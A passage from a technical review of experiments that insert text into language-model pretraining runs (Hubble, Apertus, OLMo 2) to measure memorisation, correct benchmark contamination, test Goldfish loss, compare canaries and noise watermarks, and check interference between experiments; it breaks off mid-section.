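Each perturbed model contains many experiments at once, and highly repeated test questions could affect how well the model remembers a biography. To check for such effects, Wei and colleagues trained three 1B models on 100 billion tokens, each with only one kind of insertion (copyright, privacy or test material). On its own kind of text, each model matched the one trained on all the insertions.

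This suggests that the three kinds of text interfere little with each other, but it is weaker evidence about interference within each kind. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that models memorised codes with few copies more easily when similar codes in the same run had many copies. Each of Hubble's single-domain models still mixed texts with different repetition counts, so the check could not detect that effect. The higher probabilities of held-out biographies show that inserted texts influence similar ones, at least through shared style. *Train Once, Answer All* offers a more general test for interference.

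### Using inserted questions to correct benchmark scores

When a benchmark's questions have leaked into a model's training data, its score is too high, but detecting the leak does not tell anyone how much to subtract. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose that developers insert some test questions deliberately, with known repetition counts, and hold out others. The difference between these two groups shows how training on a question changes its membership score, s. A simple formula can then convert the score of any other question into a probability that the model trained on it:

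P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × s + b))

The inserted and held-out questions determine the numbers a and b. Wei and colleagues compare three ways of using the result:

- Weighting gives each answer a weight of 1 − P, so a question that is 90% likely to have leaked counts a tenth as much as one that is certainly clean.
- Imputation ignores the model's answers. It uses another language model to estimate how likely the tested model would have been to answer each question correctly without the leak.
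- The combined method replaces each result with P × (estimated chance of a correct answer) + (1 − P) × (actual result).

Suppose the model answers a question correctly, P is 0.9, and the estimated chance of a correct answer without the leak is 0.4. The combined method scores the answer as 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.46 instead of 1.

These corrections can be tested on Hubble because the standard model gives the score without contamination. The researchers used the 8B models trained on 500 billion tokens. They set aside half of the questions, about 4,000, to fit the formula. From the rest, they repeatedly drew tests of 500 questions, 30% of which the perturbed model had trained on. The table gives the root-mean-square error on MMLU, in percentage points, over 1,000 simulated tests. In the last two columns, the leaked questions were especially easy or hard for the standard model.

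| Method | 1 copy | 16 copies | 64 or 256 copies | 64 or 256, easy questions leaked | 64 or 256, hard questions leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.8 | 6.4 | 13.1 | 0.5 | 29.2 |
| Weighting | 1.7 | 4.5 | 6.4 | 7.5 | 22.3 |
| Imputation | 3.5 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 15.5 | 10.5 |
| Combined | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 11.2 | 15.4 |

When the leak is random and heavy, the combined method reduces the error from 13.1 points to 1.8. With a single copy of each leaked question, the membership score barely distinguishes leaked questions from the rest, but the error to correct is also small.

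The last two columns are a serious caveat. If the leaked questions are easy, the model would have answered most of them correctly anyway, and the combined method raises the error from 0.5 points to 11.2. If they are hard, the method still leaves an error of 15.4 points. A developer would not normally know which case applied. The best method also varies between benchmarks. On PopQA with heavy random contamination, the combined method left an error of 9.1 points, while imputation left only 1.4.

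Weighting needed only ten inserted and held-out questions to fit a and b, whereas imputation needed several hundred clean questions to do as well. The formula can also be fitted to other kinds of text. When Wei and colleagues fitted it to Wikipedia passages, using Min-K% Prob as the score, weighting reduced the error on heavily contaminated MMLU tests from 13.1 points to 5.5, compared with 4.7 when they fitted it to MMLU questions. At 16 copies, however, the formula from Wikipedia slightly increased the MMLU error, from 6.4 points to 6.9. A developer might therefore insert general passages once and use them for benchmarks that appear later, but only to correct heavy contamination.

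The simulation favours the method in some ways. The researchers used the standard model's answers for all the clean questions, which removed random differences between the two training runs. All the leaks were also exact copies, whereas real leaks often have altered wording. Paraphrased questions did not help Hubble's models on MMLU, but a more capable model might learn from them while the original questions still got unremarkable membership scores.

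The proposal also depends on developers being willing to alter their own training data. Wei and colleagues cite Apertus as a sign that some are willing, because the developers of this family of open models inserted text to measure memorisation.

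## Gutenberg passages in the Apertus training runs

Apertus is meant for general use, unlike Hubble's research models. Its developers, mainly at EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, did not want it to reproduce copyrighted books. They first trained smaller models on book passages to study verbatim recall and tune a training method that suppresses it. They then inserted passages into the full-scale run to test the method there. The passages come from Project Gutenberg, whose books are out of copyright but resemble protected ones.

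### Up to 128 copies of a passage

In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters from scratch. Each Gutenberg passage was 8,192 tokens long and exactly filled the context window. In the dense design, models trained only on 10,000 passages, repeated 80 times. In the sparse design, passages made up 2% of the 83.6 billion training tokens, and the rest was educational web text. It included 500 different passages at each repetition count, from 1 to 128.

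The researchers prompted the models with part of a passage and compared the continuation with the original. Their main measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of tokens that occurs in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed, and divides its length by the length of the original. For example, if the original is "the old man walked slowly down to the sea" and the model writes "the man went down to the sea", the two share "the man down to the sea", which is six of the original's nine words, so the score is 0.67. A perfect copy scores 1, and unrelated book passages score about 0.18 because common words appear in the same order by chance.

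The table gives averages for the sparse design, with prompts and continuations of 500 tokens.

| Copies | ROUGE-L, 1B | ROUGE-L, 8B | Perplexity of the true continuation, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.181 | 0.185 | 16.1 |
| 8 | 0.183 | 0.191 | 3.4 |
| 16 | 0.183 | 0.372 | 1.23 |
| 32 | 0.250 | 0.710 | 1.05 |
| 64 | 0.522 | 0.888 | 1.02 |
| 128 | 0.744 | 0.965 | 1.01 |

With 8 copies, the 8B model reproduced almost none of the passages, but its perplexity on them had already fallen to 3.4. Substantial recall took about 64 copies in the 1B model, 32 in the 3B and 16 in the 8B. Hubble's 8B model also needed about a quarter as many copies as its 1B model, though for detection rather than recall. Xu and colleagues extrapolate that a 70B model might need only two or three copies.

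The 8B model could reproduce almost an entire passage. Given the first 50 tokens, it wrote the next 8,000 without a mistake for 248 of the 500 passages with 128 copies.

Larger batches increased recall. In the 1B model, increasing the batch size from 0.5 million to 2 million tokens raised ROUGE-L by up to 0.15 at high repetition counts. Chang and colleagues had also found that gains fade more slowly with large batches. But the runs with the largest batches made only a quarter as many updates, and those models predicted ordinary text worse, so batch size alone may not explain the difference.

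### Positional fragility

All these figures are for prompts that start at the beginning of a passage. Xu and colleagues also used prompts that start later, and call the number of skipped tokens the offset. At an offset of 128, a 500-token prompt consists of tokens 129 to 628, and the model has to continue from token 629.

Recall fell sharply as the offset grew, which the researchers call positional fragility. In one example, a passage with 128 copies, the 1B model continued the text almost perfectly at offset 0 but got only the first few tokens right at an offset of 128. At 2,048, it produced scattered fragments of the original among repetitive sentences.

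The best prompt length also depended on the offset. At offset 0, the start of a passage, recall by the 1B and 3B models was highest with prompts of about 50 tokens. At other offsets, longer prompts improved recall, but never to its level at offset 0. The 8B model did no better than the 3B model at offsets of 64 and 128.

The likely cause is that the opening of the passage was always available when the model learned to predict the rest, so the model could use it as a cue. A prompt taken from later in the passage lacks this cue. To check whether the cue was the text itself or the special token that marks the start of a document, the researchers retrained the 1B model so that it could not attend to that token. Recall at offset 0 hardly changed, so the text alone was a sufficient cue.

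A test at one position can therefore understate memorisation badly. Someone who prompts only with short excerpts from the middle of a passage might conclude that the model has not memorised it, even if the model can reproduce all of it from the opening. Prompting from the start comes closer to measuring the worst case, but overstates how much a random excerpt would retrieve. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem in Pythia by prompting from every position.

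The sparse and dense designs may exaggerate the effect, because every copy filled its window from the first token to the last. Many training programs cut long documents at arbitrary points, so a sentence may come early in one window and late in another.

Xu and colleagues also tried using positional fragility to protect text from memorisation. They replaced the first 4,000 tokens of every copy with text from other randomly chosen passages, so the protected text came late in the window and followed a different opening each time. ROUGE-L for the protected text stayed near 0.18 in both the 1B and 8B models, even with 128 copies.

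This protection is weaker than it seems. The 8B model's perplexity on the protected text fell from 82 with one copy to 3.6 with 128, so the model had stored much that the prompts did not retrieve. The prompts also began with the protected text, without the thousands of tokens that preceded it in training. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) reports that adding a document before the prompt changes which passages a model recalls, mainly among those near the threshold of recall, so prompts that imitate the original position might retrieve more. The method also raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by about a fifth, although scores on standard tests changed little.

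### Goldfish loss

For Apertus, the developers chose a different method, Goldfish loss, which Hans, Wen and colleagues proposed in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (2024). It never trains the model to predict certain tokens of a passage, so the model tends to go wrong at those tokens when it tries to recite the passage. It works as follows:

1. For each token, the training program takes the h tokens before it.
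2. A hash function converts these h tokens into a number between 0 and 1. The number looks random, but the same tokens always produce the same number.
3. If the number is below 1/k, the program leaves the next token out of the training objective.
4. The model still reads the omitted token as context for later ones.

The loss is then an average over only the n tokens that remain:

loss = −(1/n) × (sum of log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) over the remaining tokens)

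Suppose h is 3, k is 50 and a text contains the words "Port Ellory lighthouse green". If the hash of "Port Ellory lighthouse" is 0.013, which is below 1/50, the program omits "green" in every copy of the text. Omitting tokens at random would not work, because a token omitted in one copy would almost certainly count in the next.

Hans and colleagues first tested Goldfish loss under extreme conditions, by training a 7B model on 100 Wikipedia articles for 100 epochs. The model memorised 84 of the articles word for word with ordinary training, and none with Goldfish loss at k = 4. They also pretrained 1.1B models on 20 billion tokens, with 50 copies of each of 2,000 Wikipedia texts. At k = 4, 81% of the models' first mistakes fell on an omitted token, although only a quarter of all tokens were omitted.

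Leaving out a quarter of the tokens slows learning, so Xu and colleagues looked for a milder setting. They used the dense design to tune the method and settled on k = 50 and h = 50, which omits 2% of tokens. This still gives strong protection over long passages. Suppose a model predicts each memorised token with a probability of 0.999 and each omitted one with a probability of 0.5:

| Length of continuation | Chance of a perfect copy, ordinary training | Chance of a perfect copy, Goldfish loss |
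|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens (1 omitted) | 95% | 48% |
| 500 tokens (10 omitted) | 61% | 0.06% |

Short excerpts have much less protection, and many contain no omitted token at all.

In the sparse design, the researchers compared ordinary training with Goldfish loss, using 50-token prompts and 500-token continuations. With ordinary training, the 8B model had a ROUGE-L above 0.95 for most passages with 128 copies, but with Goldfish loss, scores stayed below 0.4. The two methods gave about the same results on standard tests. Goldfish loss did not eliminate memorisation, since scores still rose slightly with model size and repetition.

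Goldfish loss also does little to hide that a model was trained on a text. Hans and colleagues tried membership inference on models trained with k set to 3 or 4. At 0.1% false positives, the true-positive rate fell from over 95% to below 10% for a test based on the loss alone, but stayed above 60% for a test that also accounts for how much a compression program can shrink the text. Membership is probably easier to detect when training omits only 2% of tokens from the loss.

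### The probes in the full-scale run

Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) trained Apertus models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, using Goldfish loss (*Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*). To test for memorisation, they inserted 10,672 Gutenberg passages ("probes") into the training data, with up to 128 copies of each. In the 70B run, one set of probes appeared in the first 9 trillion tokens and another between 9 and 12 trillion. In the 8B run, the switch from the first set to the second came at 7 trillion tokens.

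On average, neither model reproduced the passages. ROUGE-L stayed near 0.18 at every repetition count and with prompts of 50 to 5,000 tokens. For the 70B model with 500-token prompts, it was 0.178 for held-out passages and 0.188 for those repeated 128 times. The longest unbroken match rose only from about 5 tokens to 6 or 7.

These continuations were very repetitive, which can itself lower ROUGE-L, so the researchers repeated the test with random sampling from the more probable tokens. This gave varied text, but ROUGE-L was still no higher than 0.180.

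How much Goldfish loss contributed to this result is unclear, because the developers did not train a full-scale model without it and other features of the run would also have reduced recall. A passage with 128 copies in 9 trillion tokens recurs about every 70 billion tokens, roughly a hundredth as often as in the sparse design. After the last insertions, training continued for 3 trillion tokens, or about 180,000 steps for the 70B model. In Hubble's 1B model, 36,000 steps without new copies removed all measurable memory of the inserted text. Apertus also trained on windows of 4,096 tokens, which are shorter than the probes, so no window could hold a whole copy.

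The smaller models are therefore better evidence for Goldfish loss itself. Hernández-Cano and colleagues published intermediate checkpoints of Apertus, so other researchers could test recall soon after the last insertions. That would at least separate out the effect of forgetting.

Among the 5% of probes that the models recalled best, those from the earlier set had higher scores, in some comparisons by 0.1. Hernández-Cano and colleagues call this a potential primacy effect, but warn that the two sets may differ in complexity. A primacy effect would be the reverse of Hubble's result, where models memorised late insertions more than early ones.

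The 70B model may also have trained on fewer copies of the later set than of the earlier one. The stage with the later set had about 9.3 trillion tokens of data, but the model trained on only 3 trillion tokens in that stage. If the training program drew evenly on all the data, the model trained on about a third of the later copies, so a nominal count of 128 would mean about 41. The earlier set appeared in two stages, which together would have given roughly the full count.

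### Famous texts and near-copies

Only 22 of the 10,672 probes had a ROUGE-L of 0.7 or more, and all 22 came from canonical works such as Keats's poems, Shakespeare's plays, the US Constitution and the Bible. The models also scored highly on tables, recipe lists and contents pages, but the researchers regard these as false positives because a model can often continue them from the pattern alone.

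The canonical works also occur many times elsewhere in the corpus, in slightly different versions. Goldfish loss fails on these near-copies because changing one token changes the hash at each of the next 50 positions. The training program then omits different tokens in each version, so the model can learn from one version the tokens omitted from another. With two versions, only about one token in 2,500 (2% of 2%) is omitted from both.

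Even a difference in line breaks can stop hashes from matching. The Gutenberg probes have a line break about every 21.5 tokens, so any stretch of 50 tokens contains at least two. A web page with the same words but different line breaks can have almost no matching hashes. Hashing shorter stretches, with a smaller h, would be more robust. With h = 13, a value Hans and colleagues discuss, about two-fifths of the stretches would fit between line breaks and still match. They also recommend standardising the text before hashing, which could remove differences in formatting but not in wording.

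The 22 probes are contaminated for measurement purposes because their assigned repetition counts indicate little about how often the model trained on the text. Even a held-out passage from Shakespeare is not a valid control under the rule that Cooper and colleagues propose for near-copies.

Contamination might also explain why ROUGE-L fluctuated with the offset, instead of falling steadily, for the best-recalled 5% of probes. Hernández-Cano and colleagues suggest that Goldfish loss stops the model from using a passage's opening as a cue. Even without Goldfish loss, a model that learned a famous speech from many web pages, each starting at a different line, would not depend on the probe's opening.

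The developers inserted other texts that could help answer these questions. They include random token sequences, preceded by varied text to get around the hash, and documents about the invented events in *FictionalQA*, with 10, 100 or 1,000 copies. Neither kind of text should have stray copies on the web.

### Fill-in-the-middle training

Another way to avoid contamination is to screen passages before inserting them, as von Arx and Dieudonné did in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026). They divided Gutenberg books into excerpts of 4,096 tokens and scored each with a model trained only on web text. From each book they kept the excerpt that this model predicted worst, which removes most text already familiar from the web. They then discarded near-duplicates and excerpts with a perplexity above 500, which were mostly indexes and scanning errors. This left 33,720 excerpts,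 which they divided into 12 groups of 2,810 with almost identical average perplexity. The groups had between 1 and 128 copies of each excerpt.

The researchers used these excerpts to compare ordinary training with fill-in-the-middle training, which developers often use for code-completion models. Fill-in-the-middle training splits a document at two random points and moves the middle part to the end, so the model learns to predict it from the text on both sides. Xu and colleagues had suggested that this might affect positional fragility, since a passage no longer has one fixed order.

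Von Arx and Dieudonné trained two 3B models on about 103 billion tokens each. One used ordinary training, and the other used the fill-in-the-middle format for half of the web documents and all of the book excerpts, with new split points for every copy. The two models did about equally well on standard tests.

To test recall, the researchers gave each model 100 tokens from an excerpt and calculated the probability that it would generate the next 32. They counted the text as extractable if this probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 0.81 per token. They tested ten places in every excerpt, or 337,200 in all. The text was extractable at 3,279 of these places from the ordinary model and at 2,230 from the fill-in-the-middle model.

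With 128 copies, however, the fill-in-the-middle model had the higher extraction rate. Its rate rose roughly in proportion to the number of copies, while the ordinary model's rose less with each additional copy. This is probably because ordinary training reinforces the same sequence every time, whereas fill-in-the-middle training spreads the learning over many arrangements of the text. Unlike Goldfish loss, fill-in-the-middle training does not withhold the same tokens from every copy, so enough repetition eventually leads to memorisation.

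For longer continuations, the fill-in-the-middle model needed more copies to overtake the ordinary one. It more often gave the correct text a moderate probability, while the ordinary model more often gave a long stretch of that text a probability close to 1.

Recall was much higher in both models when the prompt came from the start of an excerpt than when it came from a random place. This supports the finding of positional fragility using a different design, in which one context window could hold several excerpts.

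The fill-in-the-middle model also depended mainly on the text before the gap. Replacing that text with an unrelated excerpt almost eliminated recall, while replacing the text after the gap had a much smaller effect.

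## Ten experiments in one OLMo 2 training run

Pretraining costs so much that few researchers can afford a separate run for each question. Hubble and Apertus each put several kinds of text into one run. Bordt and Pawelczyk went further in *Train Once, Answer All*, with ten separate experiments in a single run of 210 billion tokens.

Bordt and Pawelczyk trained a copy of AI2's OLMo 2 1B, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The copy started from the same random parameters as the original and trained on the same batches in the same order, except where the experiments replaced text. AI2's run can therefore serve as the baseline, but its learning rate was still high after 210 billion tokens because AI2 trained for 4 trillion. Bordt and Pawelczyk followed AI2's schedule for 90,000 steps and then lowered the rate to zero over another 10,000. For the baseline, they took AI2's checkpoint from step 90,000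 and trained it for another 10,000 steps in the same way, without the experiments. Their own run took 15 days on eight H100 GPUs.

The experiments replaced 3.7 billion tokens, or 1.8% of the data. Of those tokens, 2.6 billion are ordinary text from a part of AI2's corpus that the run would not have reached, which makes the change less disruptive than it sounds. Six of the experiments concern memorisation, facts, contaminated tests or watermarks. Two others study mathematical reasoning and hidden trigger phrases, and Bordt and Pawelczyk report no results for the remaining two.

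### Rare, random and model-based canaries

Developers often make canaries from random tokens and find that their models memorise little, while outside researchers keep extracting real training text. *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* (Panda, Tang and colleagues, 2025) attributes this discrepancy to the choice of canary. The outside researchers find the text a model retains best, and random tokens are a poor proxy for that text.

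To find better canaries, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned ten models on chat data. Each canary was an ordinary piece of text followed by a secret of one token, which they chose in five ways:

- Random: any token in the vocabulary.
- Rare: one of the least frequent tokens in the training data.
- Rare pair: a token that hardly ever follows the one before it.
- Model-based: the token that the model considers least likely at that point.
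- New: a token that the researchers added to the vocabulary and used only in canaries.

The table gives the true-positive rate at 1% false positives for Pythia 1.4B.

| Secret | Training on the secret only | Training on every token |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.6% | 3.6% |
| Rare | 49.2% | 8.2% |
| Rare pair | 50.8% | 19.6% |
| Model-based | 49.2% | 8.0% |
| New | 43.0% | 28.2% |

The first column shows the usual setup in fine-tuning. Its figures are close to the maximum possible, because the sampling rate implies that about 37% of the canaries never appeared in training, and no test could detect those.

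The rates are far lower in the second column, which matches pretraining. Some of the drop may come from the test itself. When training covers every token, Panda and colleagues also score every token, so random variation in the ordinary text's scores can hide a small change in the secret's score.

Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated the comparison in a real pretraining run. They took synthetic conversations from a public dataset, divided them at random into 29 groups of 4,000 and held out another 34,907. The groups differed in the type of secret at the end of each conversation (rare, model-based, random or none), the secret's length (1, 8 or 32 tokens) and the number of repetitions (1, 4 or 16).

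Canaries with rare tokens were the easiest to detect, followed by those with model-based and then random tokens. Eight of the ten models that Panda and colleagues trained on every token show the same order. In the OLMo run, rare-token canaries gave some signal after 1 or 4 copies, while the other two kinds were clearly detectable only at 16 copies, or about one copy per 13 billion tokens. The measured leakage of a rare-token canary roughly doubled from 1 copy to 16, and longer rare-token secrets leaked more.

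The advantage of rare tokens is hard to interpret, though. All 4,000 conversations in a rare-token group ended with the same token, so the model could learn to expect that token after any conversation of this kind. This would not matter if the held-out conversations also ended with it, since their scores would rise equally. If they ended with a different token, the test would partly measure this general expectation instead of memory of a particular conversation. The run also did not include rare pairs or new tokens, the two strongest kinds in the table's second column.

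### Sensitive canaries and realistic ones

Canaries that a model memorises easily help find the worst case. Panda and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 with a differential privacy guarantee of ε = 4. New-token canaries gave an average lower bound of 0.97 on the actual ε, while random-token canaries gave 0.09, which is almost no evidence of leakage. But ordinary text doesn't contain newly invented tokens, so researchers can infer little about its risk from this worst case.

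The high-temperature emails that Mitchell and colleagues used in fine-tuning are a compromise. A language model writes them from a prompt that describes only the general format of the private data, so an auditor can read and repeat them without exposing anyone. The researchers inserted 3,000 emails, held out another 3,000 and tried temperatures from 0.8 to 3. At 3, the text looks almost random.

The best temperature depended on the test. Membership inference worked best with the strangest emails. When the model had to write the last 10 tokens of an email from the first 50, temperatures between 0.8 and 1.5 worked best. The pretraining experiments with CroissantLLM and Pythia showed the same split between detection and reproduction. High-temperature canaries still need testing in pretraining. With ten copies each, the emails made up 6.4% of the fine-tuning examples, far more than any developer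 would accept in a pretraining corpus.

Realism can matter more when outsiders see only text the model has written. Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025), in *The Canary's Echo*, fine-tuned Mistral 7B on film reviews and news articles and had it write new ones. A canary needed about eight times as many copies to be as detectable from this synthetic text as from the model. Stranger canaries were easier to detect from the model but harder to detect from its writing, because a model asked for a film review rarely produces anything like them. Canaries with an ordinary opening and a surprising ending worked better.

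Mitchell and colleagues reached a different conclusion with a more sensitive test. They trained a second model on 100,000 synthetic emails and tested it for the canaries. The emails written at a temperature of 3 were again the easiest to detect, but strings of random tokens were the hardest. Strange canaries may therefore influence a model's writing in ways that simply comparing wording doesn't detect.

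### Noise as a watermark

A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. At every 1,000th step of the OLMo run, the training program watermarked some of the training text by adding random noise to its embeddings, which left the words unchanged. The program saved the noise. It marked 209.7 million tokens in total, equal to 100 full batches.

To test a text later, Bordt and Pawelczyk calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the clean embeddings. It gives the direction in which a small change to the embeddings would raise the loss fastest. They then check whether this direction lines up with the saved noise:

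x = (gradient · noise) / (σ × length of the gradient)

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise, here 0.075. If the model never trained on this noise, x follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This holds for any such model, for the same reason the rank test on data watermarks is valid. Training on the noisy text shifts the mean of x away from zero.

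A threshold of 2.33 gives 1% false positives. About 9% of the marked texts exceed it if training shifts the mean to 1, and about 37% do if training shifts the mean to 2.

In the finished model, the true-positive rate was above 1% for marks from throughout the run, and later marks were easier to detect. Among texts that occurred only once, the noise was easier to detect than a rare token, and loss alone provided no information about unmarked texts.

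The comparison is somewhat unequal, because the noise test requires the gradients and a record of the exact noise, whereas the test for rare tokens needs only the model's loss. The two tests also used different texts. Only someone who controls the training program can add the noise, so the noise test is useful for a developer's audit but not for a publisher. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, originally used such noise to check unlearning methods, because a trace that persists after unlearning means that the text still influences the model.

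The noise test may pick up traces that are too faint to appear in the loss. In another experiment, Bordt and Pawelczyk replaced nine whole batches, one after each tenth of the run, with text that the baseline never trained on. The loss on such a batch was lowest about 25 steps after the model trained on it, probably because of Adam's running average of the gradient. It then rose back to the level of the baseline, so judged by average loss, the model had completely forgotten the batch.

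### Adjusting a fact's frequency during training

Chang and colleagues inserted their invented facts at fixed intervals. Bordt and Pawelczyk instead set a target for the model's knowledge and let a program decide how much text to insert. They used four of the same passages, with 10,000 paraphrases of each, and wrote four questions per passage. The program works as follows:

1. Every 1,000 steps, it measures the probability that the model gives to the correct answers, averaged over the four passages.
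2. It compares this value with a target that rises in a straight line from 0 at the start of training to 0.08 at the end.
3. If the value is more than 5% below the target, the program doubles the number of paraphrases for the next 1,000 steps. If the value is more than 5% above the target, it halves the number.

Doubling sometimes produced sudden spikes, so Bordt and Pawelczyk limited each change to 256 texts after step 19,000 and to 64 after step 59,000.

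The value followed the target with a lot of noise and ended at 0.05 instead of 0.08. The finished model answered 25% of the factual questions correctly. There were 16 questions, so that could be as few as four correct answers.

The program inserted 26 million tokens in all, or about 6.5 million per passage. Even if each paraphrase were 1,000 tokens long, the model would have trained on 6,500 versions of each passage, one every 32 million tokens. Chang and colleagues estimated that OLMo 7B can accumulate gains from a fact that appears once every 105 billion tokens. A fact may need to appear thousands of times as often as that before a model, at least a small one, can state it. Bordt and Pawelczyk add that the paraphrases came from a small language model and may have been less informative than natural text.

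The 6.5 million tokens are also not the minimum needed to learn a passage. The program inserted less text whenever the model was ahead of the target, and it spent most of the run maintaining knowledge that was needed only at the end. Hubble's 1B models remembered late insertions best, so a schedule that concentrated the same passages near the end might have needed much less text.

### Contaminated test questions

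For the contamination experiment, Bordt and Pawelczyk inserted questions from seven benchmarks together with the correct answers, and held out 10,000 other questions.

| Copies of each question | Questions | Average interval between copies |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8,000 | 52 billion tokens |
| 12 | 5,000 | 17 billion tokens |
| 36 | 2,000 | 5.8 billion tokens |
| 144 | 2,000 | 1.5 billion tokens |

Contamination raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point at 4 copies and 19 points at 144 copies. The effect increased with model size across four models from 179 million to 2.7 billion parameters.

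Results from a second set of questions make the 1-point gain uncertain. The model trained on these questions only early in the run, between about 30 and 60 billion tokens, and most of the effect had faded by the end. It was still statistically significant for questions with 144 copies and for those with 4, but not for the groups in between. Since 4 copies can hardly leave a more lasting trace than 36, Bordt and Pawelczyk suspect that the groups differed in difficulty from the start. Such a difference could easily produce a 1-point gap.

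It might also explain the lasting effect of 144 copies. Wei and colleagues found no lasting memorisation of early insertions in Hubble's 1B model, even for texts whose 256 copies were about twice as dense as those in the OLMo run.

### Completing text that the model never trained on

One experiment removed text instead of adding it. Bordt and Pawelczyk prompted AI2's step-90,000 checkpoint with the first 25 tokens of documents from its training data and collected 1,000 sequences for which it generated the next 25 tokens correctly. In their own run, they replaced every training example containing one of these sequences with unused text. They also searched the other experiments' data for exact copies, so that none could get back in.

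Their model nevertheless completed 74.4% of the sequences word for word. In the earlier study that this experiment repeats, the figure was about 40%.

The sequences suggest why. One is the start of a standard software licence, with a copyright date of 2013. Another advertises family records to relatives of people with the surname Karri, and removing it presumably leaves the same advertisement for many other surnames. Shilov and colleagues found that such near-copies are common even in a corpus already deduplicated by document.

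The 74.4% figure applies to text selected in a way that favoured easy completions, not to training text in general. But a researcher who tests for extraction makes much the same selection when counting successes. If a model correctly completes 100 such texts from web pages, the researcher might conclude that it trained on all 100 exact texts. A model that had trained on none of them might still have completed 74, a problem that using random secrets avoids.

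### Do the experiments affect one another?

Combining experiments saves money only if the results are the same as in separate runs. The experiments had very little effect on the model overall. On 10,000 benchmark questions that neither model had trained on, accuracy was 55.15% with the experiments and 55.51% without them, a difference that chance could explain. Loss on new text was 2.6100 with the experiments and 2.6088 without them, so perplexity rose by about 0.1%.

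One experiment can distort another even when the model performs normally overall. Bordt and Pawelczyk call a set of experiments independent if the outcome of each has the same distribution regardless of which others are in the run. Checking this fully is impossible because each experiment could share a run with any of 512 combinations of the other nine.

They propose a test that takes less compute and can be run before pretraining begins. Researchers train an existing checkpoint for 100 steps, with data from one experiment making up about 1% of the tokens. They then measure one outcome for every experiment, such as accuracy on the invented facts or loss on the canaries. They return to the original checkpoint and repeat this with the next experiment's data. A final run includes all the data at once. If training on mathematics problems changes the loss on canaries, the two experiments are not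 independent.

Bordt and Pawelczyk checked that the test can detect such effects by applying it to ten benchmarks. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on its harder companion, ARC-Challenge, by 6.2 percentage points. They found no significant effect of any of their own experiments on another. They got the same result with a later checkpoint and with the 7B and 13B versions of OLMo 2.

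The test lasts 100 steps, while the real run lasted 100,000, so it could miss effects that build up slowly. It cannot cover the removal of memorised sequences, because a checkpoint that has already trained on them will not forget them in 100 steps. It also misses small effects, because the outcomes fluctuate during ordinary training. Mathematical reasoning, for example, fluctuates by about a percentage point.

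Bordt and Pawelczyk also point out that their run reproduced the findings of five earlier studies. This supports the direction of the effects but not their size. The share of removed sequences that the model completed was nearly twice as high as in the original study, and we can't tell from the design whether the other experiments contributed to the difference.

A more serious limit is that the test cannot show whether some canaries in an experiment affect others, because they all go in together and the outcome is their average loss. Schwarzschild and colleagues at OpenAI found this kind of interference in fine-tuning, where canaries that appeared twice were detectable only alongside more heavily repeated ones.

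Their experiment with screenshots is better controlled, because the tested canaries kept the same codes, repetition counts and positions throughout. Adding other canaries with 8 and 16 copies raised median exposure from 4.11 to 6.99 for canaries that appeared once, and from 9.97 to the maximum of 14.29 for canaries that appeared twice.

These findings are compatible with the null result in OLMo 2, because canaries in one experiment share a format, while mathematics problems and invented facts about Mars have little in common. In Hubble, Wei and colleagues also found little interference between different kinds of inserted text. Combining dissimilar experiments in one run therefore seems reasonably safe.

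The canary experiment's results on repetition are less certain, because conversations with 1, 4 and 16 copies were mixed in one run, as in the OpenAI experiments. These conversations made up only about 0.12% of the training tokens, compared with roughly 2% of the examples in OpenAI's mixed email run, so the effect of mixing may well be weaker. But the model trained on roughly 800,000 of them, which is plenty for learning a format. Rare tokens that were detectable after a single copy might not have been if every canary had appeared only once. The ranking of rare, model-based and random tokens is more reliable, because all three kinds were in the same run with the same mix of other conversations.

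Researchers could check for this interference using little compute, with a variant of the 100-step test. They could insert only the single-copy canaries, measure how detectable those are, and then repeat the test with the 16-copy canaries added.

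## Documents assigned by coin flip in OLMo 2's mid-training

Some of Bordt and Pawelczyk's results are uncertain because their groups of test questions may have differed in difficulty from the start. Banaei and colleagues guarded against this by pairing documents of similar difficulty before deciding which to insert. They wanted to know how much a model retains of an ordinary document, such as a scientific paper or Wikipedia page, after training on it once.

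Banaei and colleagues repeated the last stage of OLMo 2 1B's training. AI2 had pretrained this model on 4 trillion tokens and then mid-trained it on another 50 billion. It ran the mid-training three times, using a different random seed each time to change the order of the data, and released the resulting models. Banaei and colleagues started from the same checkpoint, including Adam's running averages, and followed the data order of one of these runs. Their model therefore trained on the same text in the same order as AI2's model from that run, except where they had inserted documents, so AI2's model serves as the control.

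### Matching, substitution and the estimate

The researchers formed 7,814 pairs of documents, most of them from arXiv (an archive of scientific papers), Wikipedia and the question-and-answer site StackExchange. They proceeded as follows:

1. They grouped candidate documents by source and length.
2. Within each group, they sorted the documents by how well the checkpoint from before mid-training predicted them.
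3. They paired neighbours in this order, so both documents in a pair were about equally hard to predict.
4. They flipped a coin to decide which document to insert and which to hold out.

Each inserted document replaced one or more of AI2's 4,096-token chunks. If it did not fill its last chunk, the rest of that chunk kept its original text. All other chunks stayed where they were, and the total amount of training did not change. The 12,414 inserted copies made up 0.135% of the tokens.

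The main results come from 4,832 pairs in which the model trained on the inserted document only once. To check that these documents were new, the researchers searched all of OLMo 2's pretraining and mid-training data for shared stretches of at least 40 words, and replaced 156 candidates that overlapped.

For each document, they calculated a gain:

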